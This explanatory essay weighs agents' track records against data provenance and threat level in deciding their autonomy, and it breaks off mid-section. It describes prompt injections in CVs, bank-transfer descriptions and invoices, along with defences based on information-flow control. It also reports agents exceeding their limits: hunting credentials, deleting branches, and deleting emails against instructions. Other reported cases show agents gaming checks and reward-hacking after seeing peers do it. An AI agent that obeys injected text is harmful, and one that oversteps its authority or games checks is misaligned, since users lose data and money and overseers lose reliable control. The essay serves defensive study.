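# Should an AI agent's permitted autonomy depend on the threat level of its context?

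## What agents are permitted to do and how they are attacked

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, for example to send email, run code, search a database or click through a website. It works with the access rights of the person or company that gave it the task, and much of what it reads comes from strangers. Unlike a chatbot, whose errors are wrong text on a screen, an agent can delete a file or move money by mistake, so someone has to decide beforehand which steps it may take without asking.

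An agent's permitted autonomy is the set of actions it may take without prior approval. This set is usually smaller than the set of actions it is able to take. Oversight is any check on an agent's actions, before or after they run, by a person, a program or another model.

One broad view is that an agent's limits should loosen as it builds up a record of good behaviour. The other is that they should depend on the agent's surroundings: who wrote the text it is reading, how much harm an action could do, and how likely an attack is. The two views can lead to opposite decisions, because an agent with a good record may still open an email from an attacker.

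### Autonomy as a design choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that the developer chooses an agent's level of autonomy, which does not automatically rise with its capability. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which the developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and distinguishes it from agency, the capacity to act. An agent that runs all day in the background with a calculator as its only tool has a lot of autonomy but little agency, while the reverse is true of an agent that has dozens of tools but must ask before using them.

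Their argument works by construction. They hold the model, the tools, the computer and the request fixed (the user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022) and describe five versions of the agent that differ only in the role left to the user. The same five roles fit an agent that reads a company's email, matches invoices to orders and pays the suppliers:

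| Level and user's role | The research request | Paying invoices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, operator | The user plans and does the work; the agent suggests searches and summarises on request | A clerk makes each payment; the agent looks up an order when asked |
| 2, collaborator | User and agent share a plan and divide the tasks; the user can take over any of them | The clerk takes the disputed invoices, the agent takes the rest |
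| 3, consultant | The agent plans and works, asking for advice on the way; the user can request changes but may have no means of taking over | The agent prepares the payments and asks which overdue supplier matters most |
| 4, approver | The agent works alone until something blocks it or it reaches an action that needs sign-off | The agent pays routine invoices and stops for a signature on the kinds the company has listed |
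| 5, observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read the logs and press an off-switch | The agent pays everything; the clerk can read the log or shut it down |

A developer could build agents at all five levels of autonomy from the same parts, so the parts don't determine an agent's level. However, Feng and colleagues think level 1 suits high-stakes work that requires expertise, and they see a case for level 5 mainly in closed test environments or where a user's interference would make the result worse.

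Companies already let agents do less than they can. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes a product that watches a mailbox for invoices, extracts the amounts, identifies the vendor and drafts the purchase invoice. A person must approve any new vendor and turn the draft into an actual invoice. Posting the draft would take no more skill than writing it, so the limit reflects a decision about risk.

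The product also shows why a single autonomy level per agent is too coarse. It reads and drafts almost unattended but needs an approver for anything final. Permitted autonomy is easier to handle as a list of actions, though it is hard to decide which actions belong on the list. Feng and colleagues leave open how a level 4 agent could reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval, and how to stop a bored approver from approving everything without checking it.

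Their scheme considers surroundings again at a later stage, through the autonomy certificates they propose. In a certificate, an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification and operating environment. The developer has to renew the certificate if either changes. But the changes they have in mind are ones a developer would know about, such as moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. An agent's surroundings can also change depending on who writes to the inbox, which the developer would not hear about.

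### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text planted by an outsider that makes an agent act against its user's wishes. In direct injection, the attacker talks to the system himself, for instance by sending a shop's assistant a message disguised as an order from the shop. In indirect injection, he has no access to the system and leaves the text in something it will read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job candidate who hides a sentence in his CV telling the recruiter's scoring program to approve him for interview. Some vendors use the terms differently. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* calls an email "direct" injection if it tries to make an agent act and "indirect" if it tries to fool a security filter. Both are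 indirect in the usual sense, which is the one that matters for an agent handling a company's email.

Older software has a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and pass the form's text separately, so the database engine can never interpret that text as a command. A language model has no such separate channel, because it receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), from which it predicts the next token. Developers label each passage by its source, such as the user or a tool, and train models to give some labels more authority than others. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026)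 considers such labels useful engineering but says they do "not create a hard security boundary".

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that the style of a passage largely overrides its role label in a model's internal activations. They put the same passages of web text under each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then tested it on text written in the style of a user but labelled as tool output. Across four models, the classifier assigned a probability of 76 to 88 per cent to user text and at most 20 per cent to tool output.

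How strongly a command registered as the user's also predicted which attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, Ye and colleagues kept the malicious command constant and varied the text around it. The attack succeeded 2 per cent of the time when the command registered least strongly as the user's, and 70 per cent when it registered most strongly. The four models in the classifier study had 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the measurements may not carry over to the largest systems. Still, anyone automating payments has reason to worry about the paper's opening example, because a model that goes by tone will have trouble telling a manager's routine request to transfer funds from a stranger's, which may be catastrophic.

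David C calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that a less privileged party tricks into using them on its behalf. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection, and he advises designers to limit the damage a deceived model can do.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models. Every model was vulnerable, with an attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted) ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models do better. The technology site The Decoder reports that attackers had no success against Claude Opus 5 in 129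 browser scenarios. It also reports that on a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2.0 per cent of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

Calling prompt injection "unsolved" is therefore accurate about guarantees but may mislead about how often attacks succeed. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is strong evidence of progress, but if the scenarios are treated as independent trials, it is still compatible with a true success rate of about 2.3 per cent. The importance of a rate that size depends on how many people are attempting attacks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) counts four research teams that broke agents within ten days in July, days before Opus 5 appeared. Those teams meant no harm, but *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026), published the same month, reports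 that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

### Harm without an attacker

Agents also do damage when no one is attacking them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which other models, instead of the user, approve or block a coding agent's actions. It distinguishes four causes of a dangerous action.

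An overeager agent understands what the user wants but goes further than the user would approve. One such agent hit a login error during a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials without asking. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what its action will affect, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy. Prompt injection diverts the agent from the user's task to an attacker's. A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Around the time of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this kind of misalignment in practice. Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rates the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5, then the company's most capable generally available model, as "very low" and reports no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5.

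Of these causes, only prompt injection depends on an outsider. In incidents that Anthropic cites from its internal log, agents deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted changes to a live database. Anthropic attributes all of these incidents to overeagerness. A rule that tightened limits only when an attack seemed likely would have prevented none of them.

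### One agent, two situations

Suppose the finance manager asks the invoice agent to pay whatever falls due this week. The agent works from the company's own ledger, where staff have already matched the invoices to orders and the suppliers' bank details have been on file for years. An attacker has very little opportunity to interfere, but the agent might still make mistakes. It might pay an invoice twice, misread a credit note, or tidy up a supplier's account without being asked.

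An agent that reads only a company's own records is still exposed to some untrusted text, because those records contain other people's words. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test at the digital bank Bunq in which the attacker only had to send the victim €0.02 with an injection in the transfer's description field. When the victim later asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant fetched the description, and the injection could make it deliver a phishing message. A supplier's invoice reference could carry an injection into a company's ledger in the same way.

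Suppose the agent opens an email from an address it has never seen. The display name is the chief executive's, and the message approves the invoice below, which lists a new account for payment. Microsoft (2026) detected more than a million emails like this between 3 and 5 August, most of them sent to users in the United States. The senders impersonated executives and pressed accounts payable staff to send nearly $50,000, supporting the request with a fake invoice and made-up correspondence with the supplier.

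Those emails were written to fool people. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that Sublime Security observed on 22 October and that also targeted AI agents. The human reader saw an invoice for around $88,000 with a discount about to expire. The same message contained a hidden instruction for any agent processing the mailbox.

The August emails don't fit neatly into Anthropic's four causes. An agent that paid one would be doing its job on false information, which looks like an honest mistake, except that an outsider arranged it. David C's account of injection, in which a model treats data as an instruction, would probably exclude this case. The wider definition, text planted by an outsider that makes an agent act against its user's wishes, covers it. The wider definition seems more useful for setting permissions, since the company loses the same money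 to the same outsider whether or not the model treated the email as an instruction.

The agent has the same model, tools and history whether it is paying from the ledger or reading the email, but Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) would treat the two cases differently. Under the rule, an agent needs supervision if, within one session, it can process untrustworthy input, reach private data or sensitive systems, and also change things or communicate with the outside. Paying from a clean ledger involves sensitive access and the power to act. Opening the stranger's email adds untrustworthy input, so the agent then needs supervision. A company can also change the agent's surroundings. Microsoft's setup advice for the Payables Agent suggests not giving vendors the agent's mailbox address, so that employees see invoices first and can spot fraud.

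Four kinds of evidence could be used to decide whether the agent may make a particular payment, based on particular data, without approval. Each could help estimate the expected loss. The agent's track record is its past results in tests and in use, taken as evidence of what it will do next. Provenance is the record of who wrote a piece of data and what other data it derives from, which distinguishes the ledger entry from the stranger's invoice. The stakes are the size and reversibility of the harm an action could do, so they are much higher for a transfer to an unknown account than for a draft. The threat level is an estimate of how likely it is that someone is trying to attack the agent in its present surroundings. For an accounts payable inbox, it should have been higher than usual in the first week of August.

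## What a good track record shows about an agent

An agent builds up a track record simply by working. A company that has watched its invoice agent prepare 2,000 payments correctly has learned something about it, and may reasonably ask whether a person still needs to approve the next one.

### Earned autonomy

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that operators can relax approval requirements if agents demonstrate reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". They advise developers to base this decision on performance data instead of fixing an agent's autonomy in advance. Their reason is that nobody can approve every step of a long task, and people who see too many approval requests stop reading them. Their report on agents is a companion to the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a meeting of researchers,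 companies and government institutes in May 2026.

Under the same principle, human checks should depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. An agent could therefore earn the right to draft invoices alone but still need a signature for every new bank account. The principle doesn't specify how many successful tasks demonstrate reliability. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that regulation has not yet caught up with performance-based autonomy.

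Users already loosen the limits on agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops). Anthropic explains that experienced users stop checking each step beforehand and intervene when something goes wrong.

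These figures describe what users do, which may not be what they should do. People whose first sessions went badly are less likely to reach their 750th, so the experienced group probably contains more people whose work suits the agent. Anthropic adds that some of the rise may come from users changing a default they never liked. Interrupting also works better for some jobs than for others. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but a company that interrupts its agent just after a bank transfer may not get the money back.

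### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has the same unknown probability p of failing at each task, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance that it completes n tasks without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, meaning that if the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean run of n tasks would happen less than one time in twenty.

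After 300 payments without a mistake, the upper bound on the invoice agent's error rate is 1 per cent. At 50 payments a day, that still allows for one wrong payment every other day. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand takes 3,000 payments without a mistake, or sixty working days. A single mistake in n payments would raise the bound to about 4.7/n.

The number of clean trials a company needs also grows with the harm a failure would do. Suppose the company will accept an expected loss of €1 per action. If a failure costs L euros, the failure rate must be below 1/L, which takes about 3L clean trials to establish. That means 30 trials if a failure is a bad draft that wastes €10 of a clerk's time, 6,000 if it is a misdirected payment of €2,000, and 150,000 if it is a misdirected payment of €50,000. Many companies would not make that many payments in years. A record can therefore justify letting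 an agent take small, reversible actions fairly soon, but it will rarely be long enough to justify large transfers.

All of this holds only if future cases resemble past ones, because the calculation uses the same p for both.

### When an attacker chooses the cases

An agent fails more often on some inputs than on others. It may handle nearly all emails correctly but fail every time an email uses a particular wording. Its failure rate in ordinary use is an average over the emails it happens to receive.

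If one email in 100,000 contains wording that makes the invoice agent pay a stranger, and the agent never fails otherwise, it has a 97 per cent chance of handling 3,000 ordinary emails without a failure. That record would put the upper bound on its average failure rate at 0.1 per cent, which is correct, since the true average is far lower. But an attacker who discovers the wording will use it in every email, and the agent will fail each time. In symbols, if D(x) is the share of emails of type x and f(x) is the agent's failure rate on them, a clean record limits the sum of D(x) × f(x). The attacker picks the type with the highest f(x), and a clean record on ordinary email doesn't limit that rate, however long the record is.

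An attacker has to find a weakness before he can exploit it, so a record of failed attacks is better evidence than a record of days without attacks. Irarrázaval (2026) describes an unusually large record of this kind in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*. He invited the public to email his assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none succeeded. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.05 per cent on the success rate per email.

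That number is hard to apply to a normal inbox, such as an accounts payable department's, where a fraudster's email would arrive among hundreds of genuine ones. At around the 500th email, the assistant wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. When emails arrived in batches, a few obvious attacks at the start made it more suspicious of the rest, and Irarrázaval had to change the set-up so that it handled each email separately. He had also told it not to reply, to save money, so the attackers had little feedback to help them improve.

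Attackers can also learn from each other. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) argues that tests with fixed, prepared attacks give a false sense of security. It describes public competitions covering 50 agents from ten laboratories, in which participants produced a policy violation about once every 25 chats. Between 15 and 50 per cent of attacks also worked on other models. Newer models resist attacks much better, but many companies use the same model, so an attack discovered at one may work at another whose own record is spotless.

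When an agent faces a determined attacker, the cost of finding a working attack may be a more useful measure than the agent's failure rate. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, uses this measure for jailbreaks, in which users themselves get a model to break its safety rules. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Those tests concerned help with weapons and cyberattacks, so the prices don't carry over to prompt injection, but a company could measure the cost of finding a working prompt injection against its invoice agent.

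### No successes in 720 attempts

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports one of the best published records against prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to attack several coding agents in 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, running each scenario ten times. A successful attack would have caused serious harm outside the test, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, all running in auto mode with its classifier checking their actions.

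If the 720 runs are independent, the upper bound is 3/720, or 0.42 per cent. But each scenario was run ten times, and a model that recognises a trick the first time will probably recognise it again, in which case the later runs add little. If they add nothing, there are only 72 independent trials and the bound is 3/72, or 4.2 per cent.

The effective number of trials is probably somewhere between 72 and 720. Survey statisticians deal with the same problem when they interview several members of one household. For ten runs per scenario, the effective number is 720/(1 + 9r), where r is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. This gives 720 trials when r is 0, 131 when r is 0.5 and 72 when r is 1. The bound is 2.3 per cent when r is 0.5 and 4.2 per cent when r is 1. The correlation can't be estimated if none of the runs succeeds, so a cautious reader should use 4.2 per cent.

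Even that figure applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the result measures how well attacks built for one model work on its successors. A real attacker could adapt his attack to the model he is targeting. On the other hand, the testers used their own browser integration without the protections in the companies' browser extensions, so the actual products may be safer than the test suggests.

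In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve everything, but he wanted more independent confirmation that it resists injection. He did not see how it could stop an attack through a malicious software package. Weeks later, a security researcher reported a successful attack, though in small samples. This does not contradict the zero result on 72 scenarios, because that test cannot show how often an attack it did not include would succeed.

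### The OpenClaw inbox

A good record can also fail to carry over when there is no attacker. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs and a contributor to the Singapore Consensus, lost part of her inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that manages email and other chores. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the same workflow had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. She then connected the agent to her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to.

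The agent started deleting emails, more than 200 of them according to TechBriefly (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes Yue as saying, "I couldn’t stop it from my phone." She had to run to her computer to shut it down, and later called the episode a "rookie mistake".

The likely cause is compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so when a session gets too long, the software replaces older text with a summary. Yue's real inbox was much larger than the test one, and the summary appears to have left out her instruction to wait. This explanation isn't certain, because Yue says in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files but might have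 missed one. When she asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it answered that it did and had violated it. That answer doesn't rule out compaction, since her question had just repeated the rule.

If compaction was the cause, more weeks of testing on the small inbox would not have helped. That inbox could not fill the model's context, so this failure could not occur there, and Yue could not use the agent's failure rate on it to predict the rate on her real inbox. Testing the agent for an afternoon on a full-sized copy of her real inbox would have given her better evidence. A company could make the same mistake with its invoice agent by testing it on short invoices and then giving it a supplier's complete correspondence.

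An agent's teammates can also change how it behaves. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents could cheat by getting work past an automated check without doing the task properly. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. A company that tested one of these agents by itself would have recorded a low rate of cheating, which would have been accurate only until the agent joined a team.

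### Agents differ, and their records show it

The other results from Trajectory Labs suggest that a track record still has value. The same attacks succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its Full Access mode, and 5.83 per cent of the time in Auto-review mode, where an automated check reviews its actions. Against the latest Claude models, without auto mode or any other added safeguard, the attacks succeeded an average of 0.09 per cent of the time.

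The larger difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even if each scenario counts as only one trial. A rate of 19.03 per cent is 137 successes in 720 attempts, which must come from at least 14 scenarios. If GPT-5.6 Sol in Full Access and a Claude model in auto mode were equally vulnerable, a scenario that worked against only one of them would be equally likely to have worked against either. The chance that all 14 would work against the same model is about one in 8,000. The evidence on Auto-review could be weaker, because its 42 successes may come from as few as five scenarios, and the chance that all five would work against the same model is one in 16.

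GPT-5.6 Sol's two results also show that a track record applies to the whole set-up, not just the model. The same model was more than three times as easy to attack in one mode as in the other. A company that relies on somebody else's good results should therefore check that its own settings, tools and safeguards are the same.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security firm Gray Swan in December 2026, finds even larger differences in how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages each model's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. At the high end, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one test, an agent that had to free up space in a storage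 area shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using.

The estimates are imprecise because the test had only 25 scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so its rank among the best models means little. But the estimates are precise enough to distinguish 4 per cent from 60. A company choosing a model for its invoice agent should consider a difference of that size, even though the test included none of its invoices.

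A track record is useful only if it comes from the right test. Faisal reports that the ranking of models changes for indirect prompt injection, where Google's newest models were among the strongest. SmarterArticles describes a similar problem found with AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 everyday tasks that researchers at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina used to measure how often agents exceed what their users have authorised. Across four models in 24 configurations, agents overstepped in 19.2 per cent of runs, and a configuration's rate had no correlation with how many tasks its agents completed. Counting finished tasks therefore doesn't show a manager how often an agent oversteps. The researchers chose situations that encourage overstepping, so the rate in ordinary work may well be lower.

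Failures on small tasks probably deserve more weight than successes. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays the argument that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more important ones. But success on minor tasks doesn't mean an agent will succeed on important ones, as Yue's test inbox showed.

### After a model update

Most track records are partly out of date by the time anyone reads them. Trajectory Labs tested the versions available on 17 July 2026. When Anthropic published the results on 7 August, it noted in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before, which could change the results.

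Updates often improve an agent's behaviour. In Gray Swan's test of cheating, Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1 per cent and its successor, Opus 5.5, scored 4.1 per cent. But an update that improves the average can still introduce new failures. Before Anthropic made auto mode the default, the safety company Apollo Research attacked the mode's classifier, Anthropic strengthened it, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those that the old one had caught. The change was clearly worth making, but anyone relying on the old results would have expected the new version to catch that 2 per cent.

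When an agent changes, a company could count each old trial as a fraction of a new one. Suppose the invoice agent has made 3,000 payments without an error, which gives a bound of 0.1 per cent on its error rate, and the supplier then replaces the model. If each old payment counts as a tenth of a new one, the record shrinks to 300 payments and the bound rises to 1 per cent. There is no formula for choosing the fraction, but it might be high after a small correction to the classifier and close to zero for a newly trained model.

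The company can easily replace some of the lost evidence by running the new model on the 3,000 stored cases in a test copy of its system before it goes live, and comparing the results. This would catch many ordinary mistakes, but not attacks invented since those cases were stored. Without the rerun, the agent would need another sixty working days to rebuild its record at 50 payments a day. Opus 5 came out in July and Opus 5.5 was in Gray Swan's results by early December, so an agent that switched to each new release could spend more than half of a model's time in service earning back its autonomy.

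An agent can also change without an update if it keeps a memory of earlier work. Bengio and colleagues describe research by Shanghai AI Lab in which particular experiences weakened an agent's safety training, and they call self-improving agents a "moving target". Vaid found a similar effect when he gave agents a new problem and an empty team record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Tencent Cloud's Agent Runtime, one of the products in the Singapore companion report, clears an agent's memory at the end of each session. This keeps the agent closer to the one the company tested, but it discards whatever the agent has learned about the company's suppliers.

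## Limiting an agent by where its data came from

An agent's clean record shows little about how it will handle an email written to exploit it. A company can instead limit the agent according to who wrote the data behind each action. If a stranger's text could have influenced a payment, the agent has to ask for approval before making it, even if nobody has detected an attack. The rule is the same for an agent with 3,000 clean payments as for one with none.

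The technique is called information-flow control. Computer scientists developed it for conventional software in the 1970s, and several research groups have recently adapted it to agents.

### Labels and checks

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which ordinary software, running outside the model, labels everything the agent handles. Each label marks an item as trusted or untrusted, and as public or secret. For the invoice agent, the finance manager's request is trusted, the suppliers' bank details in the ledger are trusted and secret, and a stranger's email is untrusted and public.

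When the agent produces something new, the software gives it the most restrictive label of anything that went into it. A summary of the ledger and the stranger's email is therefore both untrusted and secret. In symbols, if z comes from x and y, then

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

where ⊔, called the join, picks the more restrictive value for each part of the label. Data is tainted if untrusted data may have influenced it in this way. Because nobody can reliably tell which passages a language model used, the software assumes that it used all of them, so one untrusted email in the model's context taints everything the model writes afterwards.

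Labels can also list the people allowed to read the data. If the clerk, the manager and the lawyer may read a contract, and the clerk, the manager and the auditor may read the ledger, then only the clerk and the manager may read a summary of both.

The software checks the labels before each tool call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses two policies for this check. Under the trusted-action policy, an agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if it decided on the action in a context without untrusted text. Under the permitted-flow policy, data may go only to recipients who are allowed to read it.

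A tool that sends data out needs to satisfy only one of the two policies. The manager can have the agent send a confidential figure to an outside adviser because the decision comes from a trusted context. Once the agent has read the stranger's email, it can send people only what they were already entitled to see. The permitted-flow policy limits what an attacker can gain from an injection but, as Costa and colleagues point out, doesn't stop the injection from taking over the agent.

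Neither policy prevents honest mistakes. Both would allow an agent to pay the same invoice twice if the ledger it read contained only trusted data. Kolluri and colleagues accept this, and say that flow control can replace human approval only where the approval was meant to provide security.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the planner

A simple agent with these checks is safe but often can't finish its task. Suppose the manager asks it to forward the three newest emails to a colleague. Once the agent reads the emails, its context becomes untrusted, and the software blocks the forwarding the manager requested.

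Two systems, CaMeL and FIDES, avoid the problem by storing untrusted text in variables. Costa and colleagues built FIDES at Microsoft. When a tool returns the emails, FIDES stores them and gives the planning model only a variable name, such as "read_emails_0". The planner then calls the messaging tool with that name as the message, and FIDES inserts the text when the call runs. The planner chooses the action and the recipient without seeing the emails, so its context is still trusted. The message itself is untrusted, but a policy can allow that while requiring a trusted recipient.

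If the manager wants a summary, some model has to read the emails. Both systems use a second, quarantined model that has no tools, a pattern Willison proposed in 2023. This model writes the summary into another variable, which the planner passes on without reading. An injection could make the summary false, but it could not make the quarantined model send anything. The summary also has to keep the label of the emails, or an attacker could use the quarantined model to get their text treated as trusted data. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep working across many requests, applies this rule explicitly. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the model that reads untrusted text keep its tools, because the label checks already restrict what it can do with them.

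CaMeL fixes its plan from the user's request, and nothing a tool returns can change that plan. FIDES is more flexible because its planner may open a variable and read the contents. A request such as "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" requires this, since the right actions depend on what the list contains. But opening an untrusted variable taints the planner's context, and every later consequential action then fails the trusted-action check. Hiding the text again would not help, because the model has already read it.

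As a compromise, FIDES also lets the planner ask the quarantined model a question and restrict the answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, too little to contain an injected instruction, so a company may decide to let such answers influence consequential actions. But if the question is whether an invoice is genuine, a wrong "yes" could still release €50,000.

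Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with injections planted in the data. With its policies switched on, FIDES stopped every injection. Using OpenAI's o1 model, it completed 16 per cent more tasks than a simple agent under the same policies. With the policies switched off, some attacks succeeded against every design, including FIDES. The variables alone are therefore not enough protection, because the planner can still open them.

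### Measuring autonomy by counting approvals

Earlier studies found that flow control reduced the number of tasks an agent completed, by up to 30 per cent on AgentDojo. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair because the protected agents had to work without human help, while the unprotected ones could take consequential actions that a person would first have to approve in many real products.

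They propose two measures that count those approvals. The human-in-the-loop load is the total number of approvals on tasks the agent completes. The completion rate at k (TCR@k) is the share of all tasks it completes with at most k approvals each. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks, completes three of them with 0, 2 and 5 approvals, and fails the fourth. Its load is 7, its TCR@0 is 25 per cent, its TCR@2 is 50 per cent, and its completion rate with unlimited approvals is 75 per cent.

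Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, adds planning to FIDES. FIDES doesn't give its planner the policies, so the planner may open a variable unnecessarily and have its next action blocked. PRUDENTIA gives its planner the policy for each tool and has it track the label of its own context. Before the planner opens a variable, it is supposed to write down why it needs the contents and which actions it will take afterwards. PRUDENTIA does this through instructions and an extra planning tool. The software that checks the labels is unchanged, so a bad plan requires extra approvals but doesn't weaken security.

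The table gives the AgentDojo results with OpenAI's o3-mini model, averaged over five runs.

| Agent | Approvals on completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approvals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic agent that asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic agent with flow control | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | about 17 | 59.1% |

Adding only labels and checks to the basic agent reduced approvals by a factor of 1.5, with no loss in completed tasks. The share of tasks completed without any approval was 9 percentage points higher with PRUDENTIA than with FIDES. PRUDENTIA also needed fewer approvals than FIDES, but the difference depended heavily on the model. It was slight with o3-mini, while with o4-mini PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8.

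The load counts only completed tasks, so an agent could lower it by failing tasks that need many approvals. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 73.2 per cent of tasks and FIDES 75.7 per cent. That gap is probably too small to explain a halving of approvals, though failures on a few tasks that each need many approvals could explain part of the drop.

The second benchmark, WASP, tests agents that use a web browser. In its 84 cases, the agent has to post a comment or upvote a post on a simulated copy of GitLab or Reddit while the page contains an injection. The attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6 to 61.1 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the site, but never diverted PRUDENTIA. PRUDENTIA also needed no approvals, while the basic agent needed between 1 and 3.65 per task. With every model, PRUDENTIA completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent, apparently because injected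 text no longer interfered with the planner.

WASP is close to an ideal case for this design. An agent can upvote a post without reading it, so PRUDENTIA never had to open a variable. On AgentDojo, which is more representative of office work, PRUDENTIA still needed a person for some of the tasks it completed.

The number of approvals that flow control avoids also depends on what a company would do without it. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person approves every consequential action that the labels don't clear. Anthropic's auto mode already replaces that person with a classifier, so a company that uses it has few approvals left to avoid. Flow control would add a guarantee that holds however an attacker words his email, provided the labels and policies are right. In the WASP test, PRUDENTIA blocked every attack with each of the four models, even though all four were far weaker than today's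 and the basic agent often followed the injected instructions.

### Ten tasks in one email

An agent has to let some data change its plan. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless email that lists ten tasks, each requiring a consequential action. The software labels the email untrusted because it came from outside. If the agent simply opens it, the context becomes tainted and the user has to approve each of the ten actions separately.

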